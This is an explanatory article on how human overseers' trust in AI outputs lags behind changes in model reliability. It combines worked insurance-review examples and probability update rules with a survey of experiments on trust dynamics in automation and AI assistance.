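# How human overseers' trust lags behind rapid improvements in AI reliability

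## What it means for trust to lag behind a changing system

Trust lag is the delay between a change in an AI system's reliability and the matching change in how far its human reviewers trust it or rely on it. Many organisations employ these reviewers, also called overseers, to check what their AI systems produce. A reviewer can correct or stop an output, and decides case by case how closely to look, based on how often they think the system goes wrong. Reviewers form that estimate gradually, mostly from the mistakes they have come across, but the supplier can replace the underlying model in a day.

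In a hypothetical example, a reviewer at an insurance company checks 1,000 AI-written claim summaries a week, and 10% contain an error. The supplier then carries out a model update, replacing one model version with another behind the same product, and the error rate drops to 1%. The reviewer's screen may look exactly the same, but there are now 10 errors a week instead of 100. At two minutes a summary, the checking still takes 33 hours, so the reviewer now spends 200 minutes reading for each error present, up from 20.

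In its simplest sense, reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a stated kind of task. The update raised it from 90% to 99%. The review rate is the share of outputs that a person checks (here, all of them), and the detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches. A manager can't measure the detection rate from ordinary work, because an error the reviewer misses goes unnoticed until a customer complains. Instead, the manager can mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the real outputs and count how many the reviewer finds.

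### Trust, and what people do with it

John Lee and Katrina See published a standard definition of trust in automation in 2004. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) restates it as a belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. The insurance reviewer is uncertain about which summaries are wrong, and vulnerable because they are answerable for the wrong ones they miss. Trust in this sense is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the reviewer accepts, checks or overrides a summary.

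In Lee and See's account, attitude shapes behaviour, but only loosely. Beltrão and colleagues are uncertain how far a disposition to trust carries over into action, since cognitive, social and cultural factors also play a part. If an employer requires staff to read every summary, their reliance on the system will stay the same however much their trust rises. A backlog can reduce a reviewer's checking to a glance even if their opinion of the system hasn't changed.

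High stakes can also justify checking as much as before even when trust has risen. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes to read each output and catches every error in what they read, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. At a 10% error rate, reading an output saves six minutes of repair on average, so the reviewer should read everything. If an update lowers the rate to 1%, reading saves only 36 seconds, and the reviewer should read less. But if a missed error takes a full eight-hour day to fix, reading still saves nearly five minutes after the update. The reviewer should then trust the system more but keep checking everything, so the unchanged checking would not indicate distrust.

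A trust rating can understate how much a reviewer's view of the error rate has changed, because it may average that view with judgments about other things. Beltrão and colleagues worked with the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a nine-item questionnaire whose average gives a trust score. The items cover a system's competence, its benevolence towards the user, the risk the user perceives, and the legal or contractual protection around it. A tenfold drop in errors bears on competence and probably on risk, but has little to do with the other two.

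The words people use to describe their trust are also coarse. The same team showed short videos about police facial recognition to 711 people and about biometric payment to 227, and asked them to describe their trust with one of seven phrases, from complete distrust to complete trust. In the payment study, people who chose neighbouring phrases often did not differ reliably in their questionnaire scores, and the team merged the seven phrases into four. Respondents had only seen the systems on video, so the result concerns first impressions. Still, a reviewer who "mostly" trusts a system at 90% reliability could easily give the same answer at 99%.

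Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's actual reliability on a given task. Ergonomics researchers have studied the idea since the 1980s, mainly in operators of automated equipment. Beltrão and colleagues suggest that moderate-to-high trust is generally healthy and that complete trust is a warning sign, but they stress that the interpretation depends on context. Context matters especially when the system changes, because the same trust rating may be too high for the old model and too low for the new one. No rating can therefore count as calibrated until someone has measured the current system's reliability.

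Underreliance means rejecting or rechecking a system's outputs more than its reliability warrants. Overreliance means accepting them with less checking than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

### More than one reliability

Reliability, which is a single number in the example so far, depends in practice on what counts as success. Different definitions of success give numbers far enough apart to change what a sensible reviewer would do.

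In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) compared several model versions. They wrote 544 prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge. One shows coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter in each word. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants, and the team ran each model repeatedly.

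That design yields three kinds of score. Single-try accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct. A ceiling score gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds. A floor score gives credit only if every attempt succeeds, and its strictest form also requires the model to get every variant in the family right.

The best five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and all five reached 100% on the ceiling score for families. Their strict floor scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. So a person could call the same leading model perfect, 97% reliable or 86% reliable, and have a measurement to support each description.

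The floor score is often the relevant one for a reviewer deciding whether to skip a check. A reviewer who has watched the system read ten scanned repair bills correctly tends to conclude that it can read repair bills. That conclusion holds only if success on one bill carries over to similar bills, and the families test whether it does.

These figures don't show what error rate to expect in an office, though, because Kelly and colleagues went looking for failures. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a leading model's failure on it would strike people as absurd. The prompts are also single questions with a single answer, whereas much of what reviewers see is the result of a longer series of steps.

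Suppose that settling one claim takes 20 model outputs in a row and that errors are independent. If each output is 90% reliable, 12% of claims contain no errors. At 99%, 82% do. After an update from 90% to 99%, a reviewer who sees only finished claims would see a system that made errors on most claims become one that completes most of them without any. A colleague who checks single outputs would see a system that was mostly right become slightly more so. Both could be perfectly calibrated and still disagree widely about how much the system had improved.

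### How often the model changes

A lag of a few months would matter little if models stayed in place for years. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, November 2026) reports that an AI model's half-life is about six weeks, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel. Most of the traffic in the data ran on models less than two months old.

Vercel's AI Gateway passes requests from developers' software to models from many labs. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the service handles tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, across hundreds of models. A half-life is ordinarily the time a quantity takes to fall by half. Here the quantity is usage, so the figure describes how quickly developers' requests move away from a model. It doesn't measure how fast reliability changes or how often the model behind any one product changes. Teams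 shorten the half-life whether they adopt the next version of the same model or switch to a rival. Gateway customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, and an insurer tied to one supplier probably sees fewer changes than they do.

Even with that discount, the pace is high. Vercel found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rose from less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 to second place, behind Anthropic, by July. Some customers seem to be switching to save money. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from 11% of the gateway's tokens in April to 29% in June, while their share of spending stayed below 4%. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a new model is a better one. There may not even be a single model to judge, because Vercel's high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average.

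### Four ways to be wrong after an update

Suppose first that a reviewer's trust rises too slowly, so that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct summaries both before and after the new model arrives. Before the update, the reviewer rejects 90 faulty summaries and 45 correct ones a week, so two-thirds of the rejections are right. Afterwards, the reviewer rejects 9 faulty summaries and about 50 correct ones, so only 15% are right. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but a level of suspicion that suited the old model now leads mostly to rejections of correct work. In the worst case, where the reviewer replaces every wrongly rejected summary with a faulty one, about 51 faulty summaries would leave the office each week, compared with 10 if there were no review.

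Trust can also be too slow to fall. Suppose the insurer has adjusted to the 1% error rate, and the reviewer now reads a random 100 of the 1,000 weekly summaries. The supplier then switches to a cheaper model, and the error rate returns to 10%. The unread summaries now contain about 90 errors a week, up from nine. The reviewer should notice the change, since the sample will contain about ten errors instead of the usual one. But a reviewer who had cut back to ten summaries a week would have a 35% chance of seeing no errors in the first week. Trust that falls too slowly is more dangerous than trust that rises too slowly, because overreliance reduces the evidence that would correct it, while a reviewer who checks too much wastes time but still sees how the system performs.

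Overshoot is a different failure, in which the reviewer notices the improvement but trusts the model too much. After several weeks of almost clean summaries, the reviewer starts to treat 99% accuracy as 100% and stops checking. Ten errors a week then reach customers. The same number reached them under the old model, when the reviewer caught 90 of 100 errors, so customers are no better off even though the model is ten times more reliable. Errors can also get through when the reviewer keeps checking, because people may start to miss more errors when errors are rare.

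A reviewer's mistake is hardest to notice when they judge the system's average reliability correctly but are wrong about where its errors occur. Suppose 100 of the weekly summaries depend on a photograph or scanned form and the other 900 on text alone.

| Kind of summary | Per week | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 900 | 96 | 3 |
| Photograph or scan | 100 | 4 | 7 |
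| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

While working with the old model, the reviewer learned to read the text summaries closely and skim the ones with pictures. After the update the overall error rate is 1%, and the reviewer would estimate it correctly if asked, but the old routine now directs attention to the wrong summaries. Reading all 900 text summaries can turn up at most three errors, while reading the 100 with pictures can turn up seven in a ninth of the time. The system has also become worse at pictures, even though it is much better overall. If both models worked through the same claims, at least three of the seven picture errors would fall on claims that the old model had handled correctly. Such errors lower the update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

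The numbers in the table are made up, but a real test also found unevenly distributed errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. That share partly reflects how many visual prompts the test contains, so it can't be assumed to hold for insurance claims or other work. But a model's remaining errors can cluster in ways that a single reliability figure doesn't show, and a reviewer has little time to find those clusters again for each new model. If the insurer's model were replaced after six weeks, it would have written 6,000 summaries at a 1% error rate, 60 of them wrong. A reviewer who read a random tenth would come across about six of those errors before the next model arrived, and would have to guess from them where the other 54 were.

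## How quickly a reviewer should change their estimate, and how quickly people do

A reviewer who will see only six errors before the next model arrives has to decide how much each output should change their estimate of the model's reliability. A single bad summary can spoil a sound estimate if each output counts for a lot, but if each counts for very little, the estimate will still describe the old model when the supplier replaces the new one. Probability theory gives the best weight under stated assumptions, and experimenters have compared people's behaviour with it.

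### Adding new cases to old ones

The usual starting point is the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a formula for estimating a success rate from outcomes that are either right or wrong. The reviewer begins with an estimate, p0, and a number S, which is how many past cases that estimate is worth. After watching the system for a while, they calculate:

estimate = (S × p0 + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

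The reviewer starts as if they had already seen S outputs, a share p0 of them correct, and adds the real outputs to that count.

Suppose the insurance reviewer thinks the old model is right 90% of the time, and an update raises its reliability to 99%, but nobody tells the reviewer. If S is 10, the starting estimate counts as nine successes and one failure. Of the next 80 outputs, 79.2 will be correct on average, which brings the estimate to 88.2 out of 90, or 98%. If S is 500, reaching 98% takes 4,000 outputs. The number of outputs needed is always eight times S, because the estimate reaches 98% when the old cases make up a ninth of the total.

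A reviewer who has read 1,000 summaries a week for six months, and gives each of them full weight, has an S of 26,000. At the same pace, they would need another four years, or 208,000 summaries, to reach 98%. This calculation is correct if reliability never changes, because old summaries are then as good a guide to the next one as recent summaries are, but a model update can change reliability.

### Letting old cases fade

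An alternative is to let old cases lose their influence gradually:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

Each output moves the estimate a small fraction, a, of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an error. If a is 0.02, the gap between the estimate and the true reliability shrinks by an average of 2% per output. It falls from nine percentage points to one in about 109 outputs, however long the reviewer worked with the old model.

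Faster updating also makes the estimate noisier. A single error lowers an estimate of 99% to 97%, and it takes about 54 correct outputs in a row to bring it back. Even after the estimate has settled, it is typically off by about one percentage point, so the reviewer can't reliably use it to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. Reducing a to 0.002 shrinks that typical deviation to about 0.3 points, but the reviewer then needs about 1,100 outputs to close the same gap.

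| Rule | Outputs needed to go from 90% to 98% | Time at 1,000 outputs a week |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, S = 10 | 80 | Under half a day |
| Counting, S = 500 | 4,000 | Four weeks |
| Counting, S = 26,000 | 208,000 | Four years |
| Fading, a = 0.02 | 109 | Just over half a day |
| Fading, a = 0.002 | 1,100 | Five and a half days |

The counting rule is the fading rule with an a that shrinks as cases accumulate. At each step, a equals one divided by the number of cases counted so far, including the S imaginary ones. A reviewer who starts with an S of 10 moves their estimate an eleventh of the way towards the first outcome, but only a five-hundredth of the way towards the 490th. Long experience with a stable system therefore makes the estimate more accurate but also harder to shift.

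### When a lag is reasonable

Some delay is rational if nobody has announced a change, because a good run may be luck. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the supplier replaced the 90% model with a 99% one overnight. Each correct output multiplies the odds of a replacement by 1.1, because the better model is 1.1 times as likely to produce one, and each error divides the odds by ten. If the supplier did replace the model, the reviewer needs about 83 outputs, at the average rate this evidence builds up, to become 95% sure of the improvement.

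Suppose the suspected change is a decline from 99% to 90%. Each error multiplies the odds of a decline by ten, and about 41 outputs are enough to accept it. A reviewer who reasons perfectly therefore takes twice as long to accept the improvement as the equivalent decline, so trust that rises more slowly than it falls is not by itself a sign of prejudice against the machine.

When a new model is announced, the reviewer doesn't have to detect the change and should cut S immediately, because the old cases came from a different system. The size of the cut depends on how much the two models have in common. After a minor revision, the old record may still be worth several hundred cases, but after a switch to a rival supplier it may be worth ten or fewer.

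The announcement alone doesn't justify raising p0, since the new model may simply be cheaper, but test results on similar claims would. A low S also makes the estimate more sensitive to early bad luck. With an S of 10, one error in the first five outputs lowers the estimate from 90% to 87%. This is tolerable because the estimate recovers quickly. A reviewer who knows about the change and still needs thousands of outputs to respond is giving the old record too much weight.

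### Confirming a low error rate

An estimate of 98% or 99% is only a best guess, and a reviewer who wants to skip checks also needs to know how high the error rate could still be. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is 0.99^n, which drops just below 5% at n = 299. A reviewer therefore needs about 300 error-free outputs to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, 80 error-free outputs only rule out rates above 3.7%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

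At two minutes each, 300 outputs take ten hours to read, and the reviewer will often need longer, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, produces 299 outputs without an error only 22% of the time. If one error turns up, the reviewer must read about 470 outputs in total, without finding a second error, to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If they catch only 70%, they need to check about 430 outputs instead of 300. The outputs also have to be a random sample of the work being judged, so a run of error-free text summaries doesn't show that the system handles photographs reliably. If the insurer handles 100 claims with pictures a week, the reviewer needs three weeks to collect 300 of them. If the supplier replaces the model after six weeks, half of its time in use has passed by then.

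### Inertia in people's trust

Researchers were measuring how people's trust changes from moment to moment long before language models existed. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could leave each on automatic or control it by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust after each one. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

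Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives it in simplified form:

trust now = φ × trust on the previous trial + A × performance now

This has the same form as the fading rule, with φ = 1 − a and A = a. However, Lee and Moray estimated the weights from people's ratings instead of deriving them from what a good estimate requires. A large φ means strong inertia. If φ were 0.8, a fault would still have about a third of its original effect on trust five trials later.

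Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults were spread over several trials. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

### Stronger reactions to failure

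Yang and colleagues list three properties of trust over time. Continuity means trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means failures move trust more than successes do. Stabilisation means trust settles as a person keeps using the same system.

Their own experiment had 75 participants, who studied 150 pictures and then had to pick out the familiar picture in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

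That difference doesn't establish a bias, because the counting rule also changes the estimate more after an error than after a success. For someone who estimates the aid's reliability at 80%, an error is four times as far from expectation as a success, so it should move the estimate four times as far. The participants reacted only about three times as strongly to failure as to success.

The final trust ratings are better evidence that people gave failures too much weight. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If a trust rating can be read as a percentage, which is debatable, all three groups undervalued the aid.

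The participants also responded to factors that the counting rule leaves out. The aid lost 5.0 points when its wrong advice led a person to abandon a correct answer, but 3.7 when the person ignored the advice. It gained 1.9 points when its correct advice fixed a person's mistake, and 1.2 when the person had already been right. A reviewer with the same habits would give an improved model little credit for handling cases the reviewer finds easy, even though such cases may make up most of the improvement.

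Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built the stronger reaction to failure into the Beta-Bernoulli rule. In their version, each success adds one weight to the pile and each failure adds another, usually larger, weight. If r is the system's true reliability, trust eventually settles at:

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

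One of their illustrations uses a failure weight 2.5 times the success weight. With that ratio, trust in a 90% reliable system settles at 78%, and trust in a 99% reliable one at 97.5%. Someone who weights failures this heavily would remain too sceptical however long they watched the system.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had used four simulated drones to look for threats. Its predictions were typically off by about seven points on a 100-point scale, closer than those of Lee and Moray's model. The people varied a good deal, and Guo and Yang sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", so an average curve may describe few actual reviewers.

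Experts also show all three properties. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether pills matched a prescription, with help from an image-recognition system. Trust changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct prediction and 15.80 after a wrong one, and both changes shrank with repetition.

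The ratio of about five to one would be right for someone who put the system's reliability at 84%. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose extra images that the system got wrong, so its actual accuracy in the experiment was about 79%, compared with 98.5% on the full set of images. They caution that people may react differently when errors are as rare as they were in the full set.

It is sensible for trust to stabilise while a system's reliability stays the same, as it did in the experiments by Yang's and Kim's teams. Those experiments therefore can't show whether settled trust would start moving again if reliability rose. But a large S makes trust appear settled, and a large S is the main cause of lag under the counting rule.

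### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) studied unannounced change directly, using a game. A computer drew balls from a bin in which most balls were red. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a bin in which most balls were blue. After each ball, players stated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch, so Massey and Wu could compare every answer with the correct one.

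Forty people played 18 rounds of ten balls each. The bins were similar in some rounds, with 60% red balls in one and 40% in the other, and very different in other rounds, with 90% and 10%. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%.

The right response to a blue ball depends heavily on these settings. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the first two balls are both blue. The probability that the switch has happened is 17% if the bins are much alike and the chance of a switch is 5%, but 92% if the bins are very different and the chance is 20%. A player who says 60% in both cases overreacts in the first, where the setting is stable and the signals are weak, and underreacts in the second, where the setting is unstable and the signals are strong.

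Real players did adjust to the settings, but far too little. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and not enough to the system that produced it. In their fitted model, when a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the other, players treated it as about twice as likely. When it was nine times as likely, they treated it as only about 5.5 times as likely.

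The result describes how reactions differ between settings, so it doesn't require overreaction in stable ones. In the 2005 experiment, players underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations, and did so more when signals were strong and switches were common. Outright overreaction was clearer in the follow-up by Li and colleagues, where it appeared in stable settings with weak signals.

Li and colleagues tested whether practice would correct system neglect. They had 240 students play 20 rounds each with the same bins and the same chance of a switch, and told them after every round when the switch had occurred. The neglect weakened only modestly, and most of the learning occurred when the bins were very different from each other. Reviewers usually get less feedback than these students did, since nobody tells them afterwards exactly when the system's reliability changed.

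A model that changes every few weeks is an unstable setting for a reviewer, so a sign of change deserves a large response. The players underreacted most in such settings. The right response also depends on the strength of the signal. A correct output is only 1.1 times as likely from a 99% accurate model as from a 90% accurate one, a weaker signal than any in the game, but an error is ten times as likely from the 90% model. If system neglect carries over to reviewers, they will read too much into a short run of correct outputs and too little into the first errors after a bad update.

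That prediction is uncertain, because the players knew the exact odds and reviewers don't. It also seems to conflict with the sharp drops in trust after errors in the other experiments. But the two kinds of study measured different things, and a person may well trust a system much less after an error without concluding that the system has changed.

### Moving half as far as the formula

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) applied the Beta-Bernoulli rule to people working with an AI assistant. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. On every trial, they either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer and estimated how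 likely the AI was to be right next time.

The team also measured S for individual participants by asking them, before each task, what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 70% and says they would go up to 73% or down to 63% has an S of 9. Where the answers didn't yield a usable S, the team either excluded those cases or assumed a value, and the results barely changed.

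People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the formula. The slope was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others, where 1 would mean full agreement with the formula. Because S already accounts for how stubborn people expected to be, they moved about half as far as their own earlier answers implied.

If the same habit persisted over a longer period, it could cause a very long lag. Under the fading rule, halving every step roughly doubles the number of outputs needed, from 109 to 219. The lag grows much more under the counting rule, because its steps are already shrinking. A reviewer with an S of 10 who always moved half the prescribed distance from their current estimate would need about 800 outputs to reach 98%, instead of 80. Ten trials per task are too few to show whether people keep up this habit.

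Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person who finished one task with a belief ten points higher than someone else's started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since the same assistant did all three and a person could reasonably expect its quality to be somewhat similar across them. But the carryover suggests that people don't reset S to zero when the work changes.

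### Why an unchanged report is ambiguous

An average slope of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that people often don't move at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the belief reports were unchanged after feedback. The slope was 0.494 overall, but 0.949 among the reports that changed.

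The researchers warn against concluding from those figures that people ignore most feedback and process the rest almost perfectly, because the beliefs people report may not match the ones they hold. A small change may not show up on the scale, and a tired or bored participant may leave the slider where it was.

Rounding alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person with an S of 10 starts at 90%, follows the formula exactly and rounds their reports to the nearest 5%. Their belief rises to 90.9%, 91.7% and 92.3% after the first three correct outputs, but they still report 90%. The fourth raises it to 92.9%, so they report 95%. An analyst would see three failures to learn, then a jump about nine times as large as the formula prescribes. Analyzing only the reports that changed selects for these jumps, so the slope of 0.949 can't show that people update well whenever they update.

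Participants who never changed a report in all 30 trials stated beliefs that were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. Their feedback was also just as surprising as everyone else's, so they can't have kept their reports unchanged because they were already right. Among the others, the gap fell from about 31 points to 21.

So the people who never changed their reports had something to learn, but the reports can't show whether they learned it. Likewise, a reviewer whose weekly trust rating stays at 90 after an update may have learned nothing, or may have raised their estimate to 92% and already begun to check less.

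## Laboratory experiments in which a machine gets better or worse during use

In most of the trust experiments described so far, the machine was as reliable at the end as at the start. A research group at Dalhousie University in Canada has run several studies with a simple aid that gets steadily better or worse during use. Trust followed the aid's reliability much less closely than the researchers expected.

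### A colour task with a changing aid

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a geological analyst who tests soil for acidity. On each trial, an automated aid recommended an answer, blue or orange. After a short pause, a picture of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds, with one colour covering 51% of it and the other 49%. Participants then clicked the colour they thought was dominant, while the aid's recommendation stayed on the screen. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

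After 25 practice trials without the aid, each person did 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% in the first to 100% in the sixth. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants were told that each block was a new location and that soil or environmental conditions could affect the aid's accuracy, but not whether or in which direction it would change. Every ten trials, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", and another to rate their confidence in their own ability.

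Trust fell in both groups. Among the 45 people whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly before it dropped, as one would expect if trust lags behind reliability. Among the 53 whose aid got better, trust declined steadily from block to block and didn't rise even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. Since trust fell even when the aid improved, the growing number of errors may not explain all of the fall in the group whose aid got worse.

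Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that the improving aid's reliability had started too low. On a two-colour question, an aid that is 50% reliable is no better than a coin toss, and earlier research had suggested that an aid needs to be about 70% reliable before it helps. They ran the task again with 49 new people and an aid that started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off.

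The comparison between the two starting points has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the 49 people separately instead of assigning everyone at random. During the first block, they trusted their 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid, so their trust had more room to rise. The aid that started at 50% also made 75 errors over the whole experiment, compared with 30 for the aid that started at 70%, so either the bad start or the larger number of errors may have damaged trust.

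Task accuracy didn't follow trust. In the first experiment, participants' answers got better as the aid improved and worse as it deteriorated. The people who started with a 70% aid scored between 80% and 85% throughout, even in the three blocks with a perfect aid. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake in those blocks meant rejecting a correct recommendation. Participants did this on 15% to 20% of trials, or roughly eight to ten times per block, although their trust had risen. A manager who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed this underreliance.

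### What participants could observe

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with their own judgement. Suppose a participant can pick the right colour 70% of the time without help, and the aid's errors are unrelated to theirs. The aid will agree with them on 50% of trials when it is 50% reliable and on 70% when it is perfect. Each ten-point improvement in reliability adds only four points of agreement, or two extra agreements in a block of 50 trials. Chance typically shifts the number of agreements per block by three or four, so the participant would struggle to notice any single ten-point improvement.

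Even a perfect aid would seem wrong to this participant 30% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a much clearer signal, because their agreement with the aid climbs from 50% to 90% as it improves. Rittenberg and colleagues found in both experiments that reliability influenced trust more among participants who were more confident in their own judgement. The clearer signal may explain this, if the confident participants were also more accurate.

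The calculation is a simplification, since participants saw the recommendation before the picture and may have seen what it led them to expect. It also doesn't explain why trust rose in the group that started at 70%. But people have similar trouble with modern chatbots when they can't tell whether they or the chatbot is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five hard questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot, which argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned. Students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47% right.

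When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the correct one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of errors. A good record did little to raise it further. The first four conversations established each chatbot's record, and in the fifth even a chatbot that had always been right could argue for a wrong answer. One such conversation is too few to show how people adjust to a lasting change, so the result mainly concerns what people need to judge a system at all.

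### Changes in reliance without changes in trust

Rittenberg and colleagues took the link between participants' accuracy and the aid's reliability as a sign that participants were using the aid on at least some trials. That inference is reasonable, but the link doesn't show that participants adjusted to the aid's changing quality. Someone who copies the aid on every second trial, and is right on 70% of the others, would score 60% with an aid that is right half the time and 85% with a perfect one, without changing their behaviour.

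Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance directly. Participants gave an answer, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers counted how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. The aid's reliability again varied between 50% and 100% across six blocks.

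Trust stayed flat in both groups. Switching rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid (p = 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 15% of the time) and fell by about three with the worsening aid (p = 0.05). Each trend was weak on its own, but the difference between them was statistically clear. Over the whole experiment, the trends amount to a rise of ten points and a fall of 15, while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

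Some of this movement could occur without anyone changing their opinion of the aid. When the aid is perfect, the participant is wrong in every disagreement. When it is 50% reliable, a participant who is right 70% of the time is right in 70% of the disagreements. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and give them up more easily. If participants switched in 40% of the disagreements where they were wrong and 30% of those where they were right, their overall switching rate would rise from 33% to 40% as the aid improved. That would account for seven points of the ten-point rise.

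The choice of participants is another reason for caution. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 80 of them. They excluded the other 59 because their first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which suggested they weren't paying attention. But the pictures were split 51 to 49, so some of these people may have just found the task hard. They would also have gained the most from following a good aid.

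### Feedback after every trial

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed 80 Mechanical Turk participants the true colour after every trial, so they could tell whether the aid had been right. The researchers expected this feedback to make trust follow reliability. Instead, people who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one that was 50% reliable, and neither group's trust changed measurably as the aid got worse or better. Participants' accuracy again followed the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group that started with the perfect aid.

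Giving old cases too much weight isn't enough to explain this result. A participant who applied the counting rule and gave all 300 trials equal weight would estimate the improving aid's reliability at about 50% after the first block and 75% after the last. For the worsening aid, the estimate would fall from 100% to 75%. Both groups would therefore have ended with the same estimate, but their trust ratings still differed. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people formed an early view of the aid and then paid less attention to how it performed.

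Their statistics may overstate how certain the gap between the groups is. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information in the analysis, but only 80 people took part, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's blocks as separate evidence. The absence of a trend is also an average result, and trust could have risen in some people and fallen in others.

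Other experimenters have found that people can track changes in a machine's reliability. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues, in which 260 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and answered the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" The adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

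On average, the students' estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how the students might have been learning. The best model overall combined two copies of the fading rule, one slow and one fast. In this model, a person uses the slow estimate until the two estimates differ by more than some threshold, and then switches to the fast one.

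The learning rate, a, averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 for the slow estimate, depending on the condition, and between 0.11 and 0.44 for the fast one. When a is 0.03, the slow estimate closes 70% of the gap to the new reliability in 40 trials. When a is 0.01, it closes a third. The fast estimate catches up within a few trials but jumps after every success or error.

Some of the people included in these averages hardly learned. In the condition where the adviser's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% and later recovered, a model with no learning best fit 47% of the students whose answers clearly favoured one model. Similarly, a team of reviewers with an average lag of a few weeks could include some people who adjust within days and others who never do.

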